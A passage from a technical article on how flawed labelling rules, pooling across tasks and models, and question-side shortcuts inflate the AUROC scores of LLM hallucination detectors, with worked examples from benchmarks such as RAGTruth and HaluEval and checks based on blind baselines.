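When the reference is a single word, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 labels a correct answer as correct only if it has at most five words. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is three words. ROUGE-L can also label wrong answers as correct. For example, "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes at 0.3. But *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the most common error is rejecting correct answers because they are long.

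Suppose that every word is one token, and that the model assigns a log-probability of −0.3 to "1813" and −0.2 to every other word. The total log-probability is then −0.3 for the one-word answer and −2.5 for the twelve-word sentence. A detector based on total log-probability therefore rates the sentence as more likely to be a hallucination, and ROUGE-L labels it as one. The benchmark counts this as a success for the detector, although the sentence is true.

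Perplexity would be lower for the sentence (1.23) than for the bare year (1.35), so in this example perplexity and ROUGE-L rank the two answers in opposite orders. Whether the labelling rule makes perplexity look like a better or worse detector depends on how predictable the extra words are, which varies between models.

Santilli and colleagues point out that word-overlap measures date from when researchers trained a system on each dataset, so its answers had the same format as the references. A chat model has not learned that format and often writes a sentence where the reference has only a name.

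### Random errors and shared errors

A labelling rule can make many mistakes without favouring any detector. Santilli and colleagues work out when this is the case. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, which we would get from perfect labels. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. (Santilli and colleagues call these the true positive and true negative rates, although those terms usually mean something else.)

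To compute the AUROC, we compare answers labelled hallucinated with answers labelled correct. Because some labels are wrong, there are four kinds of pairs.

| The answer labelled correct is really | The answer labelled hallucinated is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the second has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hallucinated | $ab$ | $A$ |
| Correct | Correct | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
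| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| Hallucinated | Correct | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

The last column assumes that the labelling errors are independent of the detector's score: among answers that are really correct, those with wrong labels have the same distribution of scores as the rest, and likewise among answers that are really hallucinated. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives the AUROC that the benchmark would report:

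$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same, as it does whenever $a + b$ is greater than 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) independently derives a similar result for labels flipped at random with probability $p$. Its formula, $A(1-2p)+p$, is the one above with $a = b = 1-p$, which holds when the two classes are the same size.

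The 0.5s in the table no longer hold if the labelling errors depend on something that also affects the detector's score. Suppose a rule rejects correct answers mainly when they are long, and the detector gives long answers higher scores. When two correct answers are paired, the one labelled hallucinated is then usually the longer one, so the detector's ranking matches the labels more than half the time. The other rows shift in the same direction. The measured AUROC can then be higher than the true one, which can't happen with random errors if the detector is better than guessing. If the detector gives long answers lower scores, the same rule makes it look worse than it is.

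The effect can be large, as in a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half right and half wrong. Half of each group are short and half are long, so length doesn't predict correctness. The labelling rule accepts an answer only if it is right and short.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25, labelled correct | 25, labelled hallucinated |
| Wrong | 25, labelled hallucinated | 25, labelled hallucinated |

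A "detector" that measures only length would get an AUROC of 0.83 on this benchmark, although its true AUROC is 0.5. Every answer labelled correct is short and two thirds of those labelled hallucinated are long, so it orders two thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest. A real detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.75 would get only 0.67, because $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2/3. The benchmark would therefore rank the length detector well above the real one, and adding more answers of the same kind wouldn't correct the ranking.

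Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, could bias both the detector and the labelling rule, because they make an answer less probable and less likely to overlap with the reference. A trained detector is at particular risk if its training labels come from the same rule as the test labels, because it can learn to predict the rule's mistakes.

### Changing only the labelling rule

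Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models with about seven billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence". They then scored the answers with eight detection methods, including total sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and classifiers trained on the models' activations, and compared these with the answer's length in tokens and in characters.

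They then labelled the same answers with seven rules. Some, such as ROUGE-L, measured word overlap. Others compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. The rest used a model as a judge. This was either AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, or Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to decide whether the answer matched the reference.

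The ranking of the detection methods changed with the labelling rule. Answer length was competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a judging model assigned them. The positions of total sequence probability, perplexity and the trained classifiers also changed a lot. Since the answers and the detectors' scores were the same each time, the labels must have caused the changes.

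To find out which rules to trust, the team had people rate 450 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, with four raters for each answer. The two judging models agreed best with the raters. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer if it contains every word of the reference in order, was next. These three rules also ranked the detection methods similarly. ROUGE-L F1's agreement with the raters depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold differed between datasets, and a bad one gave nearly every answer the same label.

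Recall doesn't depend on the answer's length, so labelling by recall would count the twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* as correct. But it would also count "1811, 1812 or 1813" as correct. Santilli and colleagues therefore prefer judging models, but recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

The judge that did so well belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the 450 answers. Another limitation is that the raters had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so an answer with the right year but the wrong author might count as correct if nothing in the reference contradicted it.

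### How far the scores can move

*The Illusion of Progress* reports detailed figures for two of these rules. Its team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the team counted refusals as hallucinations.

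The two rules often gave different labels. When Mistral answered NQ-Open's questions without seeing any examples first, 7.8% of its answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge, so the labels must have differed for at least 31% of the answers.

Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The published precision, recall and agreement imply that they found 70 hallucinated answers and 130 correct ones.

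| Labelling rule | Hallucinations caught, of 70 | Correct answers rejected, of 130 | Cohen's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 24 | 0.72 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge is clearly better, but these figures don't show how often either rule is wrong in general. The team included answers because the rules disagreed on them, so the sample contains more labelling mistakes than a random one would. It must also include some answers on which the rules agreed, because both rules caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations.

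The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors under each rule, again without examples in the prompt. I picked one combination of model and dataset where the scores fell sharply and one where most rose.

| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
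| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |

For Mistral on NQ-Open, length alone beats every other detector in the table when the labels come from ROUGE-L. When they come from the judge, semantic entropy ranks first and perplexity drops from second place to last.

Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L's labels to 0.584 with the judge's, a drop of about 31%. The paper gives the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives 0.5. Perplexity's margin over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent ability.

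Perplexity scores 0.584 against the judge's labels and 0.852 against ROUGE-L's. If the judge's labels are close to the truth, random mistakes by ROUGE-L can't explain the higher score, because they would have moved it from 0.584 towards 0.5. A much higher score under the cruder labelling rule is therefore a warning sign that the rule shares a bias with the detector.

It is also unclear whether the detector treats high or low perplexity as a sign of hallucination. Perplexity tended to fall with answer length for Mistral (a correlation of −0.42) and rise with it for Llama (0.84). Since ROUGE-L rejects long answers, Mistral's rejected answers should mostly have had low perplexity, and a detector that flags high perplexity would then have an AUROC below 0.5. Yet the paper reports no detector AUROC below 0.5. The team may have reversed the sign of the score wherever that gave a higher AUROC, in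 which case the 0.852 belongs to a detector that flags low-perplexity answers.

Llama's results show that better labels don't always lower the detectors' scores. On TriviaQA, perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalized entropy all scored higher with the judge's labels, and their averages over the three datasets also rose slightly. We would expect this if ROUGE-L's mistakes were mostly unrelated to the detectors' outputs and had been hiding part of a real signal, but it could also happen if the judge shared a bias with the detectors.

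The format of the answers also affects the results. When the team put five questions with short answers in Mistral's prompt, its accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% according to ROUGE-L, but fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%, according to the judge. Mistral had apparently learned to answer in the format that ROUGE-L scores as correct. In another test, the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content, and four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

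Length remained useful with the judge's labels. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.693 for Mistral over the three datasets, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under judging models, but their prompts always asked for a complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers that were as brief as possible, and suggests that a model follows this instruction more reliably when it is confident. In one of its experiments, Mistral's wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its correct ones when the prompt asked for brevity, but about the same length when it asked for detail. Length can therefore be a real clue to errors, but its usefulness depends on the prompt.

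### What a judging model fixes, and what it can add

Other comparisons also favour judging models over word overlap. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) compared three automatic rules on a dataset of ambiguous questions, and ChatGPT was by far more accurate than the other two, which included ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. But a judge's labels depend on its prompt.

The difference between faithfulness and factuality matters here too, because the short reference answer serves as the source. A judge that requires strict faithfulness to the reference would reject the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*, because the reference "1813" doesn't mention Jane Austen. Longer answers usually contain more details that aren't in the reference, so a faithfulness prompt can bring back the length bias that the judge was supposed to remove.

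To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues had three models answer 300 questions each and had a person label the 900 answers for factual correctness. They then tried seven judging models with different prompts. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge about factual correctness instead of faithfulness improved agreement with the human labels and made wrongly rejected answers a smaller share of the errors. All the automatic rules still agreed with the human labels much less than a second person did.

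High agreement can also hide errors that all go the same way. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5-mini against human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA and found 95.3% agreement. The judge missed fewer than 1% of the false answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. The real rate of rejecting correct answers may be higher, since the check left out answers that the judge had first called hallucinated and then accepted on a second look. Hedging could easily affect token probabilities as well, so a likelihood-based detector might share these errors.

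The most direct risk is that the judge prefers predictable text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' replies. They computed the perplexity of both replies under a judging model and compared how often the judge and the people preferred the first reply. Four of the six judges in the main comparison favoured the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply.

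A judge like this will tend to label false answers as correct when it assigns them high probability, and true answers as incorrect when it assigns them low probability. A perplexity-based detector that uses the same model makes the same mistakes, and the benchmark counts them as successes. Related models probably assign high probability to similar texts, so using a larger model from the same family may not solve the problem.

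This evidence is indirect, because Wataoka and colleagues studied preferences between chat replies, and a judge given a reference answer has less scope to rely on its own preferences. They also tested fairly old models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that perplexity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own output. Even among the texts with the lowest perplexity, the measure of self-preference was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, where 1 means no preference.

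Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model as both judge and detector, but add that a judge's errors are fairly rare. This limits how much those errors can inflate AUROC. Suppose half the answers are correct and the judge mislabels 5% of each class. About 10% of the pairs that AUROC compares then contain at least one wrong label ($1 - 0.95^2$). Even if the detector gained from every one of those pairs, its AUROC could rise by no more than about 0.10, for example from a true 0.65 to 0.75. The limit is much looser for ROUGE-L, which can mislabel a large share of the correct answers.

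A bias much smaller than 0.10 can still change which detector ranks first. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a detector's AUROC can vary with the choice of a single judge by a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as much as the differences between many methods. They suggest averaging the AUROC over several judges and prompts. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. Averaging won't remove a bias that all the judges share, so the judges should come from different model families.

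They also measured how much a method's results improve when a researcher chooses the labelling rule most favourable to it. Perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5% of the comparisons with averaged judges, and in 44.4% with the most favourable rule. For the lowest token probability, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%. Total log-probability reached the top three in 37.5% of the comparisons even with averaged judges, so its good results don't come only from a length bias in the labels.

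Some tasks don't require a judge because software can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a text meets a fixed constraint, such as containing certain words. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend including them, though these tasks cover only some of the errors that people call hallucinations.

### Checking a rule with a hand-labelled sample

The derivation above assumes that, among answers with the same true label, the rule's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score. A sample of hand-labelled answers is enough to test this.

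1. Write down what counts as an error. Raters need to know whether to check claims that the reference doesn't mention, and what to do with refusals and hedged answers.
2. Draw a random sample of answers and have at least two people label each one. They should not see the automatic label or the detector's score. If the labelling rule makes few mistakes, add extra answers on which two rules disagree, but record how often you sampled each group so that you can weight the results.
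3. Take only the answers that people marked correct, and split them into those the rule accepted and those it rejected. Compute the AUROC of the detector's score for telling the rejected ones from the accepted ones. It should be near 0.5. If it is well above 0.5, the rule tends to reject the correct answers that the detector also finds suspicious.
4. Repeat this with answer length in place of the detector's score. Then do both tests on the answers that people marked as hallucinated.
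5. Compute the detector's ordinary AUROC on the whole sample, once with the human labels and once with the automatic ones. Do the same for length.

In the example with 100 answers, the rule accepts every short correct answer and rejects every long one, so the fourth step would give an AUROC of 1 for length. For the detector that ignores length, the third step would give about 0.5. The rule would only pull that detector's own score towards 0.5, but it would still make comparisons with length-dependent detectors unfair.

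These tests need a sample with enough mistakes by the labelling rule. If people mark 200 answers as correct and the rule rejects 40 of them, the AUROC in the third step has a margin of error of about ±0.10. With only 10 rejected answers, the margin is about ±0.18, so a result of 0.6 would be little evidence of a bias. If the sample does reveal a bias, the first things to change are the judge's prompt and, if the judge is related to the model whose likelihoods the detector uses, the judge itself. Comparing answers of similar length can help when length is the shared cause, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels.

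## Checking whether the mix of tasks and questions gives the label away

A benchmark can leak its labels even when a model made the errors naturally and people labelled them correctly. Most benchmarks combine several kinds of task or question, and models make far more mistakes on some kinds than others. A detector can then score well just by recognizing the kind of task or question, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

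### How pooling creates a score

Suppose a benchmark contains two tasks with 100 responses each. In task A, 90 responses are hallucinated, and in task B, 30 are. A rule that scores every response in A as 1 and every response in B as 0 depends only on the task, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 120 hallucinated responses and 80 correct ones, which form 9,600 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct response.

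| Hallucinated response from | Correct response from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | Right order |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tie |
| B | A | 30 × 10 = 300 | Wrong order |

With each tie counting as half, the pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a general formula for pooling over mathematics problems, which works equally well for tasks:

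$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both responses come from the same task. In the example it is 0.31, so more than two thirds of the score depends on comparisons between responses from different tasks.

A detector can benefit from the mix of tasks without identifying the task if its average score differs between tasks, as average token probability easily can. The next table uses the same two tasks and assumes that perplexity is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every group. The second column is for a detector that can't separate true from false within either task, and the third is for one with a modest ability to do so.

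| Average perplexity in A compared with B | Pooled AUROC if 0.50 within each task | Pooled AUROC if 0.65 within each task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations higher | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| The same | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Pooling can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one. In the last row, a detector that works in both tasks looks slightly worse than guessing when the tasks are pooled.

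### What happened on RAGTruth

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models respond to 2,965 prompts, each containing the material the response should rely on. In 989 prompts, the model had to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages, and in 943 it had to summarize a news story. The other 1,033 were data-to-text prompts, which asked for a description of a restaurant or nightlife business based on customer reviews and a JSON record. Two people independently checked each response for statements that the material contradicted or did not support, and a third reviewed large disagreements.

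RAGTruth's errors occurred naturally and its labels come from people, so it avoids the problems of HaluEval and of word-overlap labels. But 69% of the data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 29% of the answers and 30% of the summaries. This is partly because the annotators counted it as a hallucination when a field such as outdoor seating was empty and the response said there was none.

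In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) broke the rates down further and tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else.

| Model that wrote the responses | Hallucinated: data-to-text | Hallucinated: answers | Hallucinated: summaries | AUROC of flagging all data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
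| GPT-4 | 28% | 4% | 8% | 0.776 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26% | 8% | 6% | 0.762 |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 38% | 65% | 0.727 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 52% | 46% | 0.712 |
| Llama-2-13B | 95% | 40% | 31% | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-70B | 84% | 32% | 22% | 0.759 |

They compared this rule with published detectors. *ReDeEP* (2024) introduced a detector of the same name, which uses a model's internal computations to estimate how much the model draws on the supplied material and how much it adds from its stored knowledge. SAPLMA is a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on a model's activations. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the rule had a pooled AUROC of 0.712, above SAPLMA's 0.704 and close to the 0.733 and 0.746 of ReDeEP's two versions.

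We can reconstruct the rule's AUROC from the published precision figures. The test set has 150 prompts for each task, and the figures imply that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 123 of its data-to-text responses, 52 of its answers and 51 of its summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and does not flag 197 of the 224 correct ones (87.9%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two percentages, which is 0.712.

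Dubanowska and colleagues then computed the detectors' scores within each task. They reran SAPLMA, which did better than it had in the *ReDeEP* paper, and trained a simple logistic regression on the model's activations.

| Detector, on Llama-2-7B's responses | Data-to-text | Answers | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP (first version) | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
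| SAPLMA | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every pooled score is higher than all three within-task scores it combines. Only 27% of the pairs in the test set compare two responses to the same task. ReDeEP's AUROC is about 0.55 on those pairs and about 0.80 on the rest, where the rule's AUROC is 0.79. Nearly all of ReDeEP's margin over guessing therefore comes from comparing responses to different tasks. The within-task scores are uncertain by about ±0.1, which is too little to change this conclusion. Logistic regression does have some ability to detect hallucinations within each task, though much less than its pooled score suggests.

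To check that activations reveal the task, Dubanowska and colleagues trained another logistic regression to recognize the JSON prompts. Its AUROC was 1.0.

### Why the same thing can happen with probabilities

The pooling calculation applies to any score whose average differs between tasks, whether the detector uses token probabilities or, like ReDeEP and SAPLMA, a model's internal state, which contains far more information. A description based on a JSON record repeats names and addresses from the prompt, while an answer to a question may paraphrase several passages, so their tokens probably differ in predictability. Data-to-text responses also average 159 words, compared with 119 for answers, and length lowers total log-probability. A classifier trained on token probabilities can combine these differences to recognize the task.

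In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty measures, many computed from token probabilities, on RAGTruth's pooled tasks. For Llama-2-13B, response length in tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46. This model hallucinated in 95% of its data-to-text responses, so length probably did well partly because it helps identify the task, though they didn't separate the tasks.

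Perplexity doesn't always benefit. The *ReDeEP* paper gives it a pooled AUROC of 0.509 for Llama-2-7B and 0.624 for Llama-3-8B. Without scores for each task, we can't tell whether 0.509 means perplexity has no signal or that a real signal and a difference between tasks cancel out, as in the last row of the perplexity table above. The paper's perplexity figures are also identical to four decimal places for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which looks like a copying error. *TPA* (2025), which proposes a later detector, repeats these figures.

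None of this is a fault in RAGTruth itself. Niu and colleagues reported results for each task alongside the overall figures, but some later papers reported only the overall ones.

### Pooling over the models that wrote the responses

RAGTruth's hallucination rates differ between models as much as between tasks. Across the whole dataset, a rule that flags every response not written by an OpenAI model would have an AUROC of 0.70. Ranking responses by the hallucination rate for their combination of task and model would give 0.84. Neither method uses any other information about the individual response.

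*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth's test set, apparently with all tasks and models pooled. It compares them with ReDeEP's 0.733, which was for Llama-2-7B's responses alone. We would expect about the same pooled score from a detector that recognizes only the task and the model that wrote the response, though the new detector may well be better than ReDeEP.

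Correcting for differences between models can also leak the label. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored RAGTruth's answers by how well their sentences matched the retrieved passages. The pooled AUROC over six models was 0.556. Correct answers scored higher on average than hallucinated ones for the three Llama models but lower for the other three. Shen therefore reversed the sign of the scores for those other three, which raised the pooled AUROC to 0.669.

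Shen concludes that pooling had hidden a signal. But the AUROC was only 0.524 among the Llama models' answers and 0.509 among the other models', so nearly all the improvement must come from comparing answers across the two groups. Reversing the sign for one group changes where its scores lie relative to the other's, so the scores can reveal which group an answer came from. Just flagging every Llama answer would give an AUROC of about 0.64.

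### When the question alone predicts the error

A benchmark with a single task can have the same problem at a finer scale, because some questions are harder than others. Bulut used a public collection of 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 solutions from one model. A classifier using the model's activations after the first four tokens predicted which solutions would be correct with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. When Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUROC fell to 0.496, because the classifier had learned which problems were hard.

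Most benchmarks have only one response per question, so this comparison isn't possible. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose a substitute, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), which estimates how well one can predict a model's errors from the question alone. In their main experiments, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer the questions and labelled each answer automatically. They then embedded only the questions with Sentence-BERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier to predict from the embeddings whether Llama had answered correctly. The AQE is the classifier's AUROC on new questions.

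Sentence-BERT can represent a question's subject and format, but it is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's internal state. The method also doesn't require listing the possible shortcuts or labelling them by hand. Seo and colleagues measured AQE on six datasets and also tried to remove some shortcuts from four of them.

| Dataset | AQE | After removing shortcuts | What they changed |
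|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | Tested on new subjects |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | Removed comparison questions |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.62 | Tested on new subjects |
| HaluEval | 0.68 | – | – |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.68 | – | – |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | Removed true-or-false and numerical questions, tested on new subjects |

Another table in the paper gives 0.68 for the original HotpotQA. Question information alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on two of the datasets and came close on the others. A detector that scores 0.70 on such data may have learned nothing about the individual answer.

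Often a simple cue, such as the type of question, helps predict the label. On Mintaka, Llama answered 73% of the true-or-false questions correctly but only 40% of the numerical ones. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Many answers to questions about people's fields are therefore wrongly labelled as hallucinations, and a classifier can learn to flag the whole category.

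Seo and colleagues subtract AQE from a detector's score to estimate how much comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On ParaRel, a classifier trained on Llama's activations had an AUROC of 0.89, only 0.06 above AQE. But AUROCs aren't additive. Suppose the question and the model's state provide independent, normally distributed signals, each with an AUROC of 0.70. The best combination has an AUROC of 0.77, so subtraction attributes only 0.07 to the model's state, although that signal alone is 0.20 better than guessing. A detector that barely exceeds AQE may still use a useful signal from the model's state, but its score isn't good evidence of one.

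The subtraction also doesn't apply to a plain confidence score. Seo and colleagues argue that a single number can't hold much information about the question, and they found that removing shortcuts usually changed confidence scores less than activation-based ones. But a single number can still reflect the type of question. A yes-or-no question has only two likely first words, so the model tends to give its answer a high probability, and such questions are easier to get right by luck. On ParaRel, the average probability of the most likely first tokens scored 0.71 on familiar subjects and 0.60 on new ones.

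### When it helps to know which questions are hard

A detector is arguably useful if it finds errors, however it does so. In the example with two tasks, a reviewer with time to check 100 of the 200 responses would find 90 of the 120 hallucinations by checking task A, compared with about 60 by checking at random. Bulut accepts that predicted difficulty can help decide which questions to send to a stronger model. *RAGScope* (2026) evaluates its detector partly for a single review queue that combines several tasks, and a pooled score is a reasonable measure for that purpose.

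A detector that has learned which tasks have higher error rates can help decide which questions to spend effort on, if the differences in error rates are the same in use as in the benchmark. These differences can change with the model. On RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of its data-to-text responses, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 52% of its question-answering responses. A detector that has learned to give higher risk scores to data-to-text responses would therefore wrongly rank GPT-4's data-to-text responses as riskier than Llama's answers.

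Knowing how difficult a question is doesn't help a user choose between two answers to it, or decide which sentence of a response to correct. It also adds nothing if the user already knows the task, since a table of past error rates would give the same information. For a company that uses a model only to write restaurant descriptions, the relevant result is in the data-to-text column, where ReDeEP scored 0.395.

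### How to check a benchmark

The first step is to count the hallucinated and correct responses for each task, source dataset, question type and generating model, and for combinations of these. If the hallucination rates differ, the next step is to compute each group's rate on the training data, use it as the score for every test response in that group, and compute the pooled AUROC. This AUROC shows how well a detector could do by recognizing the group alone. AQE serves the same purpose for question difficulty.

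The next step is to compute the detector's AUROC within each group, keeping the direction of the score the same for every group. The average of these AUROCs is a stratified AUROC. A plain average treats all groups equally, while weighting each group by its number of pairs gives the within-task part of Bulut's formula. The separate scores are also worth reporting, because averages can hide differences that matter. For example, *RAGScope*'s detector did better than a simple word-overlap score on question answering but worse on data-to-text (0.663 versus 0.713).

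Scores from small groups can be unreliable. GPT-4 hallucinated in about 4% of its answers on RAGTruth, which would be about 6 in a group of 150. With so few hallucinations, a detector that guesses at random could easily score anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. It helps to combine groups with similar hallucination rates and to collect more responses from groups where hallucinations are rare.

If the benchmark is still under construction, developers can sample several responses to each question and label them all. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question removes differences in task, subject, question type and difficulty. The result applies only to questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

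## Comparing the detector with baselines that cannot know the truth

Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question requires data that most published benchmarks lack. A quicker check that works on nearly any finished benchmark is to train a blind baseline, a simple predictor that lacks the information needed to tell true from false, and compare its score with the detector's. If an answer's length alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, a detector's 0.96 on the same data is poor evidence that it recognizes errors.

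### Where the idea comes from

Researchers working on natural language inference used such baselines years ago. In that task, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker contradicted it by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

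*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier on only the hypothesis, represented as a collection of words and two-word phrases. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

*HypoNLI* (2020) traces the problem to the way people write such data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds it in hypotheses written by language models too, where classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI. Chatbots write many of the false answers in hallucination benchmarks, so a detector that succeeds on two benchmarks built this way may be relying on the same cue in both.

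Membership inference, which is closer to our subject, means determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Many methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examines eight datasets for testing these methods. In one of them, WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the others are pages from after January 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best published method caught 43.2% of the training texts. A rule that used only the dates in the text caught 52.3%, and a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, caught 94.7%.

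Blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets, sometimes narrowly (an AUROC of 0.753 versus 0.745 on one of them). Das and colleagues conclude that the evaluations give no evidence about whether the published methods detect training data. They claim only that those methods could be working by reading dates.

### Four baselines, from crude to strong

For a hallucination benchmark, it makes sense to start with the crudest baseline and add information one step at a time. The step at which the score jumps suggests what the cue might be.

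| Baseline | What it sees | What it lacks | A cue it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words or characters | All of the wording | Padding in the false answers |
| Punctuation and first words | Final full stop, opening word, negations, hedges | Nearly all of the content | True answers that open with "No" |
| Bag of words | Which words the answer contains | Word order, question and source | A chatbot's favourite phrases |
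| Small text classifier | The whole answer | Question and source | Sentence patterns and style |

On HaluEval's question-answering part, where the false answers are much longer, the first step is nearly enough. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a second-step baseline, a logistic regression with six inputs: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how often it repeats words. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.973.

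Length explains less on MedHallu, a benchmark that pairs conclusions from medical abstracts with false ones written by a model. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.710 there, and all six features gave 0.821.

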